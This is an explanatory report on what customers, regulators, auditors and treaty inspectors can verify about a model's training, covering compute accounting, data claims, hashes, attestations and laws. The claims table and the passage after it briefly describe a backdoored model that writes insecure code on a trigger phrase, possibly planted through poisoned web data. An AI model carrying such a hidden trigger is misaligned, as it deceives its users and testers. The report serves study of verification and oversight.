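# What outsiders can verify about how an AI model was trained

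## How a training run works and what it means to verify a claim about one

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a cluster of computers produces by processing an enormous amount of text. The organisation that trains the model, the developer, knows which text was used, what its engineers changed during training and how much computing power it used, but hardly anyone else does. In verification, an outside party, the verifier, checks the developer's account against evidence. The verifier may be a customer, a regulator, an auditor or a treaty inspector. When the claims in the developer's account are stated exactly enough to test, they fall into nine kinds.

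Research on verifying claims about training is at an early stage. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, observed that people trusted such claims because they assumed well-known companies would not lie about their training data. The three researchers doubted that this trust would last as more organisations learned to build models and as states built military models that their rivals had good reason to distrust. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, still listed verifying training data, computing workloads and model properties among the unsolved problems.

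### From raw data to a released model

Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example for explaining the stages of a training run because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes each one at length.

Data preparation comes first. The team extracted text from web pages, dropped sites with adult content or large amounts of personal information, and removed duplicates by web address, document and line. They then used classifiers to select higher-quality text, some of them trained on labels from an earlier model, Llama 2. About 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) remained, roughly half of them general knowledge and the rest mathematics, code and other languages. "The training data" can mean the raw pages, the cleaned collection or the exact sequence of tokens fed to the model, and a claim that is true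 of one may be false of another.

Pre-training from scratch starts with random weights. The model predicts the next token throughout a batch of text, and an optimiser, the rule that turns errors into adjustments, changes the weights so that those predictions would have been slightly better. Each round is called a step. Meta planned 1.2 million steps for the main phase, and pre-training used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). The machines periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights. Towards the end, Meta trained on longer passages, then on a mix with more high-quality text, and averaged several checkpoints to produce the final weights.

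A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning trains it further on chosen examples. Meta ran six rounds of fine-tuning, using example answers to imitate and human judgments of which of two answers was better. Models had generated most of this material. The imitation part took 8,500 to 9,000 steps. An undeclared extra round of that size could be too small to show up in a rounded compute total and still change how the model behaves.

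Many developers add a reinforcement learning stage, in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a design in which the trainer saves the weights at every step, so that the copies of the model writing the answers still match the trainer after a machine failure. Nobody can list this stage's data beforehand, because the model has not written it yet.

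At release, the developer either publishes the weights or keeps them private and sells access over the internet. Often it first stores the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the model cheaper to run but means customers use a different version of the weights from the one testers examined. The developer then updates the model, sometimes without changing the product's name. A customer who reads an assessment in March and uses the model in June needs a way to tell whether it is still the model that was assessed.

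### Why one run is hundreds of jobs

The chips in a training cluster work in lockstep, so one faulty chip can halt thousands. Software now usually removes the faulty machine and restarts the job from a checkpoint, though engineers sometimes do this themselves.

The classic record of a training run is Meta's, for OPT-175B, which it trained in late 2021 on 992 graphics processors (GPUs, the usual chips for this work). *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and over 100 machines were cycled out of service. Meta also released the day-to-day logbook, which has 114 pages, as it announced in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022). *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on these records, estimates that the job was running only 52 to 59 per cent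 of the time.

The engineers also changed the training setup during the run. When the loss, the measure of prediction error, shot up, they returned to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. They tightened a cap on the adjustments, tried a different optimiser and went back to the old one, and moved to a newer version of the training software. Some of the computing went into branches they abandoned, so anyone reporting a compute total honestly has to state whether it includes them.

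Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs and counted 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and about 78 per cent of those had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. The other 47 were planned, for firmware upgrades or changes to configuration or data. Automation had improved a great deal since OPT. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and useful training filled more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time. During the run Meta also raised the share of non-English text and mathematics, added newer web pages and cut back material it had come to rate as poor, so a data list drawn up on the first day would have been wrong by the last day.

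Newer, larger runs have similar problems. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs they expect a failure every 18 minutes, and a full restart would take ten of those minutes. They instead let only the affected group of GPUs drop out while the others keep training, so the amount of data used in each step depends on which machines were broken at the time. Some faults change the model without stopping the job. In one case, engineers found that a machine's miscalculation had changed 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion, by more than ten million each.

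Engineers order many of the restarts. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one model that went through 28 runs in ten days on 1,000 GPUs. It also reports that, across all of the company's language-model jobs, engineers ordered 9,582 restarts in three months to adjust code or data. After such a restart, ByteDance's staff sometimes go back a few steps and check that the loss curve repeats bit for bit. Outsiders would like to run a larger version of this test.

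Smaller projects' training runs are also interrupted or changed partway through. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup Inc., 2026) reports 224 multi-machine training sessions in 73 days on the 504-GPU cluster that trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week on the 480 GPUs used to train K2, an open model. Its builders kept 360 checkpoints, partly so that each relaunch would lose little work. Marin, another open project, added a normalisation step to its 32-billion-weight model mid-run, kept the optimiser's accumulated state and continued training without starting again.

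A large training run is a long chain of jobs, each starting from a checkpoint that an earlier job saved. A verifier who pictures the run as one program with fixed inputs and one output will misread the evidence about it, especially signed records of software builds, which usually describe such a program.

### Model M

The cases above are too complicated to use as a running example across claims, so we will use an invented model instead. Its developer declares the following.

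| Item | Declared value for Model M |
|---|---|
| Training data | data set D |
| Starting point | random weights (trained from scratch) |
| Chips | 5,000, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second |
| Utilisation | 40 per cent |
| Running time | 46.3 days |
| Pre-training total | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Afterwards | one fine-tuning step |

"Step" in the last row means a single further training job on a smaller set of examples, and not a single adjustment of the weights. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training actually achieves; chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. The total follows by multiplication:

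- 5,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second = 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at peak
- 5 × 10¹⁸ × 0.40 = 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second achieved
- 46.3 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 4 × 10⁶ seconds
- 2 × 10¹⁸ × 4 × 10⁶ = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

These are realistic values. In the main configuration for Llama 3 405B, each GPU achieved 400 trillion FLOP per second at 41 per cent utilisation, which implies a peak of about 10¹⁵. Model M's total is roughly a fifth of Llama 3's. The 46.3 days include only the time when the job was running. If it was running 90 per cent of the time, the run would take about 51 calendar days, and an outsider would have only the developer's word that the chips did no other work during the other five.

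### What counts as a check

Choi and colleagues describe verification with a framework that computer scientists use for proofs. The developer, whom they call the Prover, gives the verifier a training transcript: the data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved along the way. The verifier runs a set of tests on the transcript and accepts or rejects it. A sound procedure must, with high probability, accept an honest transcript and reject a false one, even if the developer put a lot of effort into forging it.

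A test can easily meet either condition alone, by accepting every transcript or rejecting every one. The first is harder to meet than it looks, because an honest transcript of a messy run is full of restarts, rollbacks and changed settings that a strict test might mistake for tampering. On the second, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier who wants to use far less compute than the original run must test samples, and will then almost certainly miss a forgery that differs from the truth in only a few documents. For Model M, such a test might catch a developer who replaced a tenth of D, but would be unlikely to catch one who added a handful of pages.

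### Hashes, signatures and attestations

Most of the evidence a developer can hand over relies on a few tools from cryptography. The basic one is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Under SHA-256, a common choice, "hello" gives a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. The same input always produces the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A customer can therefore hash the downloaded weights of Model M and compare the result with the hash the assessors published to check whether the file is the one they assessed.

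A digital signature shows that a particular private key signed an exact message. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. If Model M's developer signs the hash of the weights, a customer can detect whether a download site has swapped the file. The signature doesn't show that the developer is telling the truth, and anyone who steals the private key can also produce valid signatures.

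A hash commitment lets a developer fix the contents of a file early and reveal them later. On the first day of training, Model M's developer sends a regulator the hash of the file that lists D in order. A year later, it hands over the file and the regulator hashes it. If the two hashes match, the developer has not rewritten the list in between. Choi and colleagues have developers commit in advance to the random seed, the number from which the software derives its "random" choices, so that a dishonest developer cannot pick a convenient one afterwards. A short or guessable secret needs random padding before hashing. Without it, anyone could discover a seed below a thousand by hashing all the candidates and seeing which one matched.

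A Merkle tree extends this to long lists. With four files, A, B, C and D, the developer hashes each one, joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the pair, does the same for C and D, and then hashes the two results together. The final hash, called the root, stands for all four files. To prove that C belongs to the set, the developer shows C, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. The verifier can recompute the root from these without seeing the other files. For a million files, the proof needs only 20 hashes.

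An attestation is a signed statement about an object or a machine. For example, a build server might sign a statement that a job used data with hash x and code with hash y to produce weights with hash z. Its reliability depends on who controls the key and what the signer could observe. If the developer owns the server and can reprogram it, the developer can make it sign any statement. If the signer copied x from a form an engineer filled in, the attestation is evidence only of what the engineer entered.

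### Correct and complete

Suppose that Model M's developer gives an auditor an inventory of D that lists 1,000 files and a hash for each. The inventory is correct if every file it lists exists, has the listed hash and went into the training. It is complete if it lists every file that went into the training.

To test correctness, the auditor can draw 50 entries at random from the developer's list of 1,000 and ask for the files. If 50 of the 1,000 entries were false, the sample would include at least one of them with a probability of about 93 per cent, and a larger sample would raise that probability. But if all the entries are true and the developer also trained on a 1,001st file, sampling cannot find that file, however many entries the auditor draws, because they all come from the developer's own list. Hashes and signatures do not solve this problem, since they protect the entries the developer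 declared but do not reveal files it left out.

Checking that a list of what went into a training run is complete requires evidence from outside the list. A warehouse auditor would walk along the shelves to look for items missing from the inventory. For a training run, the nearest equivalents are a total, such as chip time, that the declared items must add up to; a recorder that captures every file the cluster opens; or traces that undeclared material left in the finished weights.

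Compute figures have the same weakness. Meta AI noted in its announcement of OPT-175B that most published carbon footprints of models omit the research and experiments before the final run, and that this work can take ten times as many resources as the run itself. Model M's figure of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore be correct for its pre-training run while the whole project used nearly 10²⁶.

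## What customers, regulators, auditors and treaty inspectors want to know

Model M's developer has declared a data set, a training procedure and a total of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Few verifiers need to check all three. A hospital that buys access to Model M has little use for the compute figure, but an arms-control inspector may need little else. A regulator can also demand documents and impose fines, while most customers can only send prompts to the finished model and read the answers.

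### Customers

Suppose a software company builds a medical-records product on Model M. It wants to know whether the model now answering its users is the one it tested before signing the contract. It also wants to know whether the developer trained Model M from random weights, as declared, or adapted another company's model, in which case that model's licence terms and faults might carry over. Finally, it would like to know what text Model M was trained on, in case the developer had no right to use some of it.

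A company that downloaded the weights can use a hash to check that they are the ones it tested. Many customers instead send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and they have to trust the operator to load the right weights. A contract can penalize a false answer about which weights are running, but the customer still has to find out that the answer was false.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market (a "provider") must give up-to-date documentation to the businesses that build on the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets this duty and others. They do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A business that believes a provider has broken the Act can complain to the AI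 Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The complaint must give reasons, and a customer who cannot see the model's weights or training records will often have few to offer.

The customer cannot tell from the documents whether Model M has changed, because the Commission and the customer mean different things by "the same model". The Commission treats a model as starting with the large pre-training run, and counts everything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, as part of the same model. If the developer fine-tunes Model M again in May and puts a compressed copy on its servers in June, the Commission still considers it the same model. But the weights are different, so the customer's test results from March may no longer apply.

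A customer that adapts Model M also has a reason to ask how much compute trained it. The European Commission generally treats a business that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For Model M that threshold is about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the Commission expects few modifications to reach it at present. But if the developer keeps its figure secret and the customer cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that the law classes as posing systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other models. Model M's declared total puts it in the second group, so the customer's threshold would drop to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about eighty times lower. A customer that exceeds the threshold has to document the modification and publish a summary of the data it added.

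### Regulators in the European Union

Under the Commission's indicative test, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Model M took eighty times that much compute. Its developer must therefore keep technical documentation for the AI Office, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. The Commission issued a template for the summary on 24 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' client alert *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*.

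The developer states in the summary what it used, and also commits in the copyright policy to leaving some works out, because EU law lets rights holders reserve their works from text and data mining. A provider has to identify and respect those reservations. A newspaper that reads Model M's summary may learn that the developer used web pages, but probably not whether its own articles were among them.

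Developers who publish their weights under a free licence still have both duties because, according to the European Commission, such a release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data. Providers who released a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If they no longer have some of the information about the data, or could retrieve it only with a disproportionate burden, they may disclose and justify the gap instead. So even the developers of some models in use today may be unable to give a full account of the data.

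If a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that it matches the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Because developers reserve chips long in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before pre-training starts. Model M's developer, at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, need not notify the Commission, but it should keep tracking the total for as long as it develops the model.

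Whether Model M stays under the threshold depends on which compute the developer counts. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the Commission gives examples of what to include and what to exclude.

| The developer must count | The developer need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Testing the model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave |
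| Generating private synthetic data, including samples it threw away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training any earlier weights it started from or merged in | Training a larger model whose behaviour this one learned to imitate (distillation) |
| | Research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning |

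Model M's training compute is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP below the threshold. If its developer had started from an existing model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the total would be 1.3 × 10²⁵, over the threshold. The words "random weights" in the declaration therefore have legal consequences. If Model M had instead learned from the answers of a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, that model's training would add nothing to the total, though the compute used to generate the answers would count if they were private. A customer therefore cannot tell from the compute figure where Model M came from. The lists also omit training steps that engineers later roll back, which were common in the OPT logbook. The general rule suggests that a developer could leave these steps out, since they did not contribute to the final weights, but the Commission does not spell this out.

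The European Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer judges accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The developer can add up its GPU use or calculate the operations from the model's design. If the developer of Model M honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵, and the top of that range is over the 10²⁵ threshold. An error in one input would be enough to hide this, since the run would have reached 10²⁵ if the chips ran at 50 per cent utilisation instead of 40. Developers who notify the Commission must give the total to two significant figures, though the second means little with a margin this wide. They must also describe their method, which will be more useful than the second digit to anyone checking the figure.

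Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations of a model, order changes or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if the provider failed to notify it. It plans to start with informal cooperation and to focus on whether developers who signed an approved code of practice follow it. Developers who haven't signed should expect more requests for information and for access to their models. This is strong access on paper, but in practice the AI Office will mostly see the documents developers give it, and will have to trust that they are complete until it has reason to look further.

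The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and its 30 per cent and one-third rules may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, despite urging from experts and EU governments. The 30 per cent and one-third rules come from the guidelines of 18 July 2025. In a July 2026 briefing, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, so either the firm got the year wrong or there is a newer version.

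### Regulators in the United States

California's law on large AI models took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois's heaviest duties start a year later. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), all three laws apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and put most of their duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Lawyers disagree about New York's law, which, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), covers only models that also cost more than $100 million in compute. A federal executive order of June 2026 set up a government review of new models that is voluntary for developers.

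Model M would have to use more than twelve times as much training compute to fall under any of the state laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes in the total the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition does not mention experiments, so a project that used nearly 10²⁶ FLOP, most of it on research, could produce a model well below the threshold.

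A developer above the line does not have to tell Illinois how far above it is. It must publish the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarize how they assessed catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and publish a "framework" explaining how they manage these risks. Neither the framework nor the other disclosures have to describe the training data. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and the framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The ban would not cover a lie about data set D unless it related to catastrophic risk or the framework.

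Each developer works out for itself whether it has passed 10²⁶ operations, so if one concealed a larger run, the state would have no filing to check. An employee might report it. The Illinois law protects staff who deal with safety incidents if they report violations, but that protection may not cover an engineer who only schedules jobs on the cluster.

### Auditors

Illinois was the first state to require annual outside audits. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, the developer must hire an independent third party to examine its compliance. It is unclear from the commentary whether New York also requires an audit. Capitol News Illinois describes a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough, while Latham & Watkins lists none.

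The auditor has good legal access. The developer must provide all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it published, though it may insist that the auditor read them on site without taking notes or making copies. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer pays the fee but cannot make it depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, in which the auditor has to describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed. Readers can therefore tell whether the auditor looked at training records or only at policies.

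The Illinois General Assembly limited the audit to the developer's internal controls and its duties under one section of the law, which covers the framework and the published reports. That section doesn't require developers to describe their training data accurately or measure compute. An auditor could therefore find full compliance at a company that had misdescribed all its training data, unless the company had made promises about data in its own framework. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations only determines which companies need an auditor, so a company could avoid the audit by falsely declaring 8 × 10²⁴.

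The audit partly covers changes to the model. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised modification and how they decide when a changed model needs a new report. An auditor can check whether they followed their own rules. If Model M were covered, the auditor might ask why the developer published no new report after the extra fine-tuning in May. To ask this, the auditor would have to know about the fine-tuning, normally from the developer's records.

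*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much deeper audits, which would give auditors access to the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company divided its computing power, and its staff. Because audits differ so much in what they can establish, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4.

At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues regard as the peak of current practice, auditors examine one system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more widely at the organisation. The group recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At AAL-4, auditors monitor the company continuously and can rule out deception on any matter of substance.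 The group says that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

For Model M, an auditor at AAL-1 could ask for the inventory of D and check some of its entries. Only an auditor near AAL-4 could conclude that M was trained on nothing but D, because that requires ruling out that the developer hid a file from the auditor as well as from the public. The proposal also addresses the customer's problem that a model can change after it is tested. Each finding would be issued with the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when they were no longer met.

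Several members of the group work at organisations that test AI systems and could benefit if audits became common. Their verdict on the top two levels goes against that interest, which makes it more credible.

### Treaty inspectors

A treaty inspector has a harder job than a regulator, because the government that hosts the developer may be helping it cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines how states could check each other's compliance under these conditions without exposing weights, data or code to theft. It covers only computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Model M, which used 5,000 chips for about seven weeks, is at the lower edge of that range.

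They split the task into declared and undeclared computing, with two goals for each.

| Computing | What inspectors have to establish | In Model M's case |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | Models and their outputs came about as the developer claims | D, random weights, one fine-tuning step and 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP really led to these weights |
| Declared | Models, data and code have the properties that the rules require | The weights pass the agreed safety tests |
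| Undeclared | Declared work accounts for all use of known data centres | The 5,000 chips did no secret work while the run was interrupted |
| Undeclared | Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rules | The host country has no second cluster |

The gaps between Model M's jobs show why the known data centres matter. During the roughly 4.7 days when the job was interrupted, the chips could have done about 8 × 10²³ FLOP of other training at the declared speed.

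Baker and colleagues describe six ways to gather the evidence, which they call layers: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power, programmes for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. They argue that any one layer could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully, so if one of several failed, the others would still work. No layer is fully built yet, and the group expects that a determined state could get round the technical layers until much more research is done. Whistleblowing and interviews need little preparation, but they work less well when few people know about the violation or when those people are loyal.

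Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute holds that AI far more capable than people would probably wipe out humanity. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Model M, at eight times the upper limit, would be illegal, as would several existing models. The drafters estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B.

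Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips would come later. To check for chips elsewhere, the coalition would trace the supply chain, require owners to report their chips, watch power consumption and inspect sites that governments had not declared, which are known as challenge inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

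That last rule works better for the upper limit than for the lower one. An H100 has roughly the peak speed of one of Model M's chips, so a legal group of 16 running at 40 per cent utilisation performs 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. It would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10²². The coalition would have to find unapproved runs just above the lower limit in some other way. Those runs are also far too small for the system that Baker and colleagues describe.

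Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that better algorithms could make a run below the limits dangerous. Baker and colleagues add that proving a run's size does not show whether the size limit reduces the risk. An inspector who confirms how much compute a run used may still know little about what the model can do.

### Nine claims about Model M

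Customers ask about data and changes, regulators about data and compute, and treaty inspectors about all three. Each subject covers several claims that need different evidence. The table lists the nine claims for Model M, each with a fact that would make it false.

| Claim | What the developer asserts about Model M | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Data: inclusion | Every file in D went into the training | Engineers skipped 40 of the files after a restart |
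| Data: exclusion | No articles from a newspaper that reserved its rights went in | One of the web collections in D holds copies of them |
| Data: exhaustiveness | Pre-training used nothing but D, and fine-tuning nothing but its declared examples | The developer also used a 1,001st file |
| Modification: identity | The weights serving customers in June are the ones that testers examined in March | The developer put a compressed copy on its servers in May |
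| Modification: procedure | Random weights, one run on D, one fine-tuning step, nothing else | An engineer ran a second fine-tuning step |
| Modification: behaviour | The model has no concealed behaviour | It writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase |
| Compute: run total | Pre-training took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Utilisation was 50 per cent, so it took 10²⁵ |
| Compute: developer total | All related work, including experiments and abandoned branches, came to a stated total | The total leaves out a test cluster |
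| Compute: absence | The developer has made no undeclared run above 10²⁵ FLOP | It finished one last winter in another country |

The developer can be truthful about one data claim and lie about another. If it used all of D and a library of pirated books as well, inclusion is true and exhaustiveness is false. Exhaustiveness is the most useful claim to a verifier, because once it is established, the verifier can check whether any data was left out by searching the declared files. It is also the hardest to establish, because the developer must show that it used nothing else. A newspaper only needs exclusion for its own articles, and the developer might agree to have someone search for those without showing D to anyone.

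Checking identity shows whether two sets of weights match, but not how the first set was produced. If someone planted a hidden behaviour in Model M before the testers saw it, a matching hash shows only that the customer's copy has the same behaviour. The declared procedure can also be accurate when the claim about behaviour is false, for example if hostile web pages in D planted the trigger phrase without the developer's knowledge. Conversely, an undeclared fine-tuning step that corrected how the model writes dates would make the declared procedure inaccurate but leave the claim about behaviour true.

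A claim about training compute can't be tested until it is clear which compute counts. The EU's total for a model covers more than a single training run but less than all the compute the developer used. It includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data and to train any earlier weights, but leaves out experiments. To check a claim that no undeclared training run took place, the verifier has no declared run to start from. A complete total of the developer's compute would settle that claim for that developer, as long as it covered every chip the developer used, including rented ones. It would not help a treaty inspector who suspected a different company or a government laboratory.

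### Which verifier needs which claim

In the next table, "auditor" means the auditor that Illinois will require from 2028, since none of the other laws requires a yearly audit.

| Claim | Customer | EU regulator | Auditor (Illinois) | Treaty inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | If it paid for particular data | In summary form | No | If a rule covers data |
| Exclusion | Yes | Yes, for reserved works | No | If a rule covers data |
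| Exhaustiveness | Rarely | In summary form | No | Yes |
| Identity | Yes | In part | In part | Yes |
| Procedure | Yes, above all the starting weights | In part | In part | Yes |
| Behaviour | Yes | Mainly above 10²⁵ FLOP | In part | Yes |
| Run total | If it modifies the model | Yes | Only to decide who needs an audit | Yes |
| Developer total | No | No | No | Yes |
| Absence | No | Yes, for models on the EU market | No | Yes |

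The partial entries have different causes. The EU regulator needs part of the procedure claim because the compute used for fine-tuning and for training earlier weights counts towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. It needs part of the identity claim because a provider's documents should describe the model now on sale. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer carried out the risk assessments in its framework. Those assessments concern behaviour, but the law does not require the auditor to test the model. An auditor at one of the upper levels that Brundage and colleagues define would need most of the claims in the treaty inspector's column.

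Two verifiers checking the same claim can't always accept the same evidence. A European regulator can start from the developer's own total for a training run, because it can later demand the records behind the figure and impose a fine if they don't match. A treaty inspector has no such power over a foreign developer whose government is protecting it. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation, as nuclear inspectors have done. That helps when a developer refuses access to the cluster, but not when it hands over a complete and convincing false record.

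## Signed build attestations

Software companies also have to convince outsiders that a file came from the process they describe. A build turns source code into the file that customers run, and an attacker who breaks into that step can add something harmful that never appears in the source. Many projects therefore publish a build attestation, a signed record of which service built the file and from which inputs, with each release. Model M's developer could publish the same kind of record with its weights, treating the training run as the build and data set D as one of the inputs.

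### What the record contains

Build attestations commonly use a format called in-toto. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes the three layers of an attestation signed with the signing system Sigstore. The innermost layer is a statement that lists the name and hash of each file it covers. An envelope around the statement carries the signature, and a bundle around the envelope holds the certificate or public key needed to check the signature. Sigstore ties each signature to an online identity and records it in a transparency log, a public list that outsiders can search.

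A second standard, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa"), defines what the statement contains. It is an industry specification for recording how a file was produced, in a record called provenance, and for deciding how far to trust that record. The table shows the main fields in version 1.2, filled in as if Model M's pre-training had run as one uninterrupted job.

| Field | What it holds | For Model M |
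|---|---|---|
| Subject | Name and hash of each output file | The weights file and its hash |
| Build type | The kind of process, which tells a reader how to interpret the rest | Pre-training from scratch, version 2 of the developer's recipe |
| External parameters | What the person ordering the job chose | The code repository, the settings file, the name of D |
| Resolved dependencies | Files the job fetched, with their hashes | The exact version of the code, the 1,000 files of D, the software libraries |
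| Builder identity | The platform that ran the job | The developer's training cluster |
| Run details (optional) | Job number, start and finish | Job 4471, 1 November to 17 December |

According to the record, the developer's cluster received an order to run version 2 of the pre-training recipe with a particular settings file. It fetched a specific version of the code and the 1,000 files of D, ran from 1 November to 17 December, and produced a weights file with a particular hash. The cluster then signed the record with its own key.

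A second record would cover fine-tuning and list the pre-trained weights as an input. If the developer had started pre-training from another company's weights, those would also belong among the dependencies. The claim that Model M started from random weights therefore depends on the list not omitting any other weights file.

### Levels and checks

The strength of the record depends on the platform that produced it, and SLSA grades platforms by level.

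| Build level | What the platform must do | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produce provenance | Mistakes; anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | Run the build on a hosted service, which generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | Also keep builds from influencing one another, and keep the signing key out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

A customer who wants to check Model M's record first decides which builders to trust, and up to which level. The customer then checks the signature against the builder's key, hashes the downloaded weights and compares the result with the hash in the record's subject field. Next, the customer checks that the builder, code repository, build type and settings match what they expected. SLSA advises verifiers to reject any setting they do not recognise. Finally, the customer can look up the dependencies' own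 attestations, where they exist.

Level 3 prevents an engineer who submits a training job from altering its record. The platform's administrators still can, and the specification does not account for malicious ones. When the developer owns the cluster, the engineer and the administrators work for the same company. Level 3 can then reassure a customer who trusts the developer but worries about a rogue employee. Gan and Ghodsi cite one such case, in which a ByteDance intern sabotaged the company's models. A regulator who suspects the company itself gets little more than the company's signed declaration. According to SLSA's documentation, it offers no remedy against a malicious producer of closed-source software.

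A cloud company that rented out the cluster could act as the builder instead, and the regulator would have more reason to trust its signature. But the company would know only what passed through its own control system, because the developer decides what happens inside the job.

### A harmful package with valid provenance

The record of a build job can be accurate even when much has gone wrong inside the job. For example, on 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 harmful files across 42 packages of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, on npm, the registry from which programmers download such code. The packages carried valid provenance. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), publication took six minutes.

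SLSA (2026) traced the attack. The attackers proposed a change from their own copy of the project, and a badly configured test job ran their code with the project's privileges. The code planted altered files in a cache that later jobs reuse. When the official release job loaded the cache, the attackers' code ran inside that job, took its identity token from memory and used the token to sign and publish the packages.

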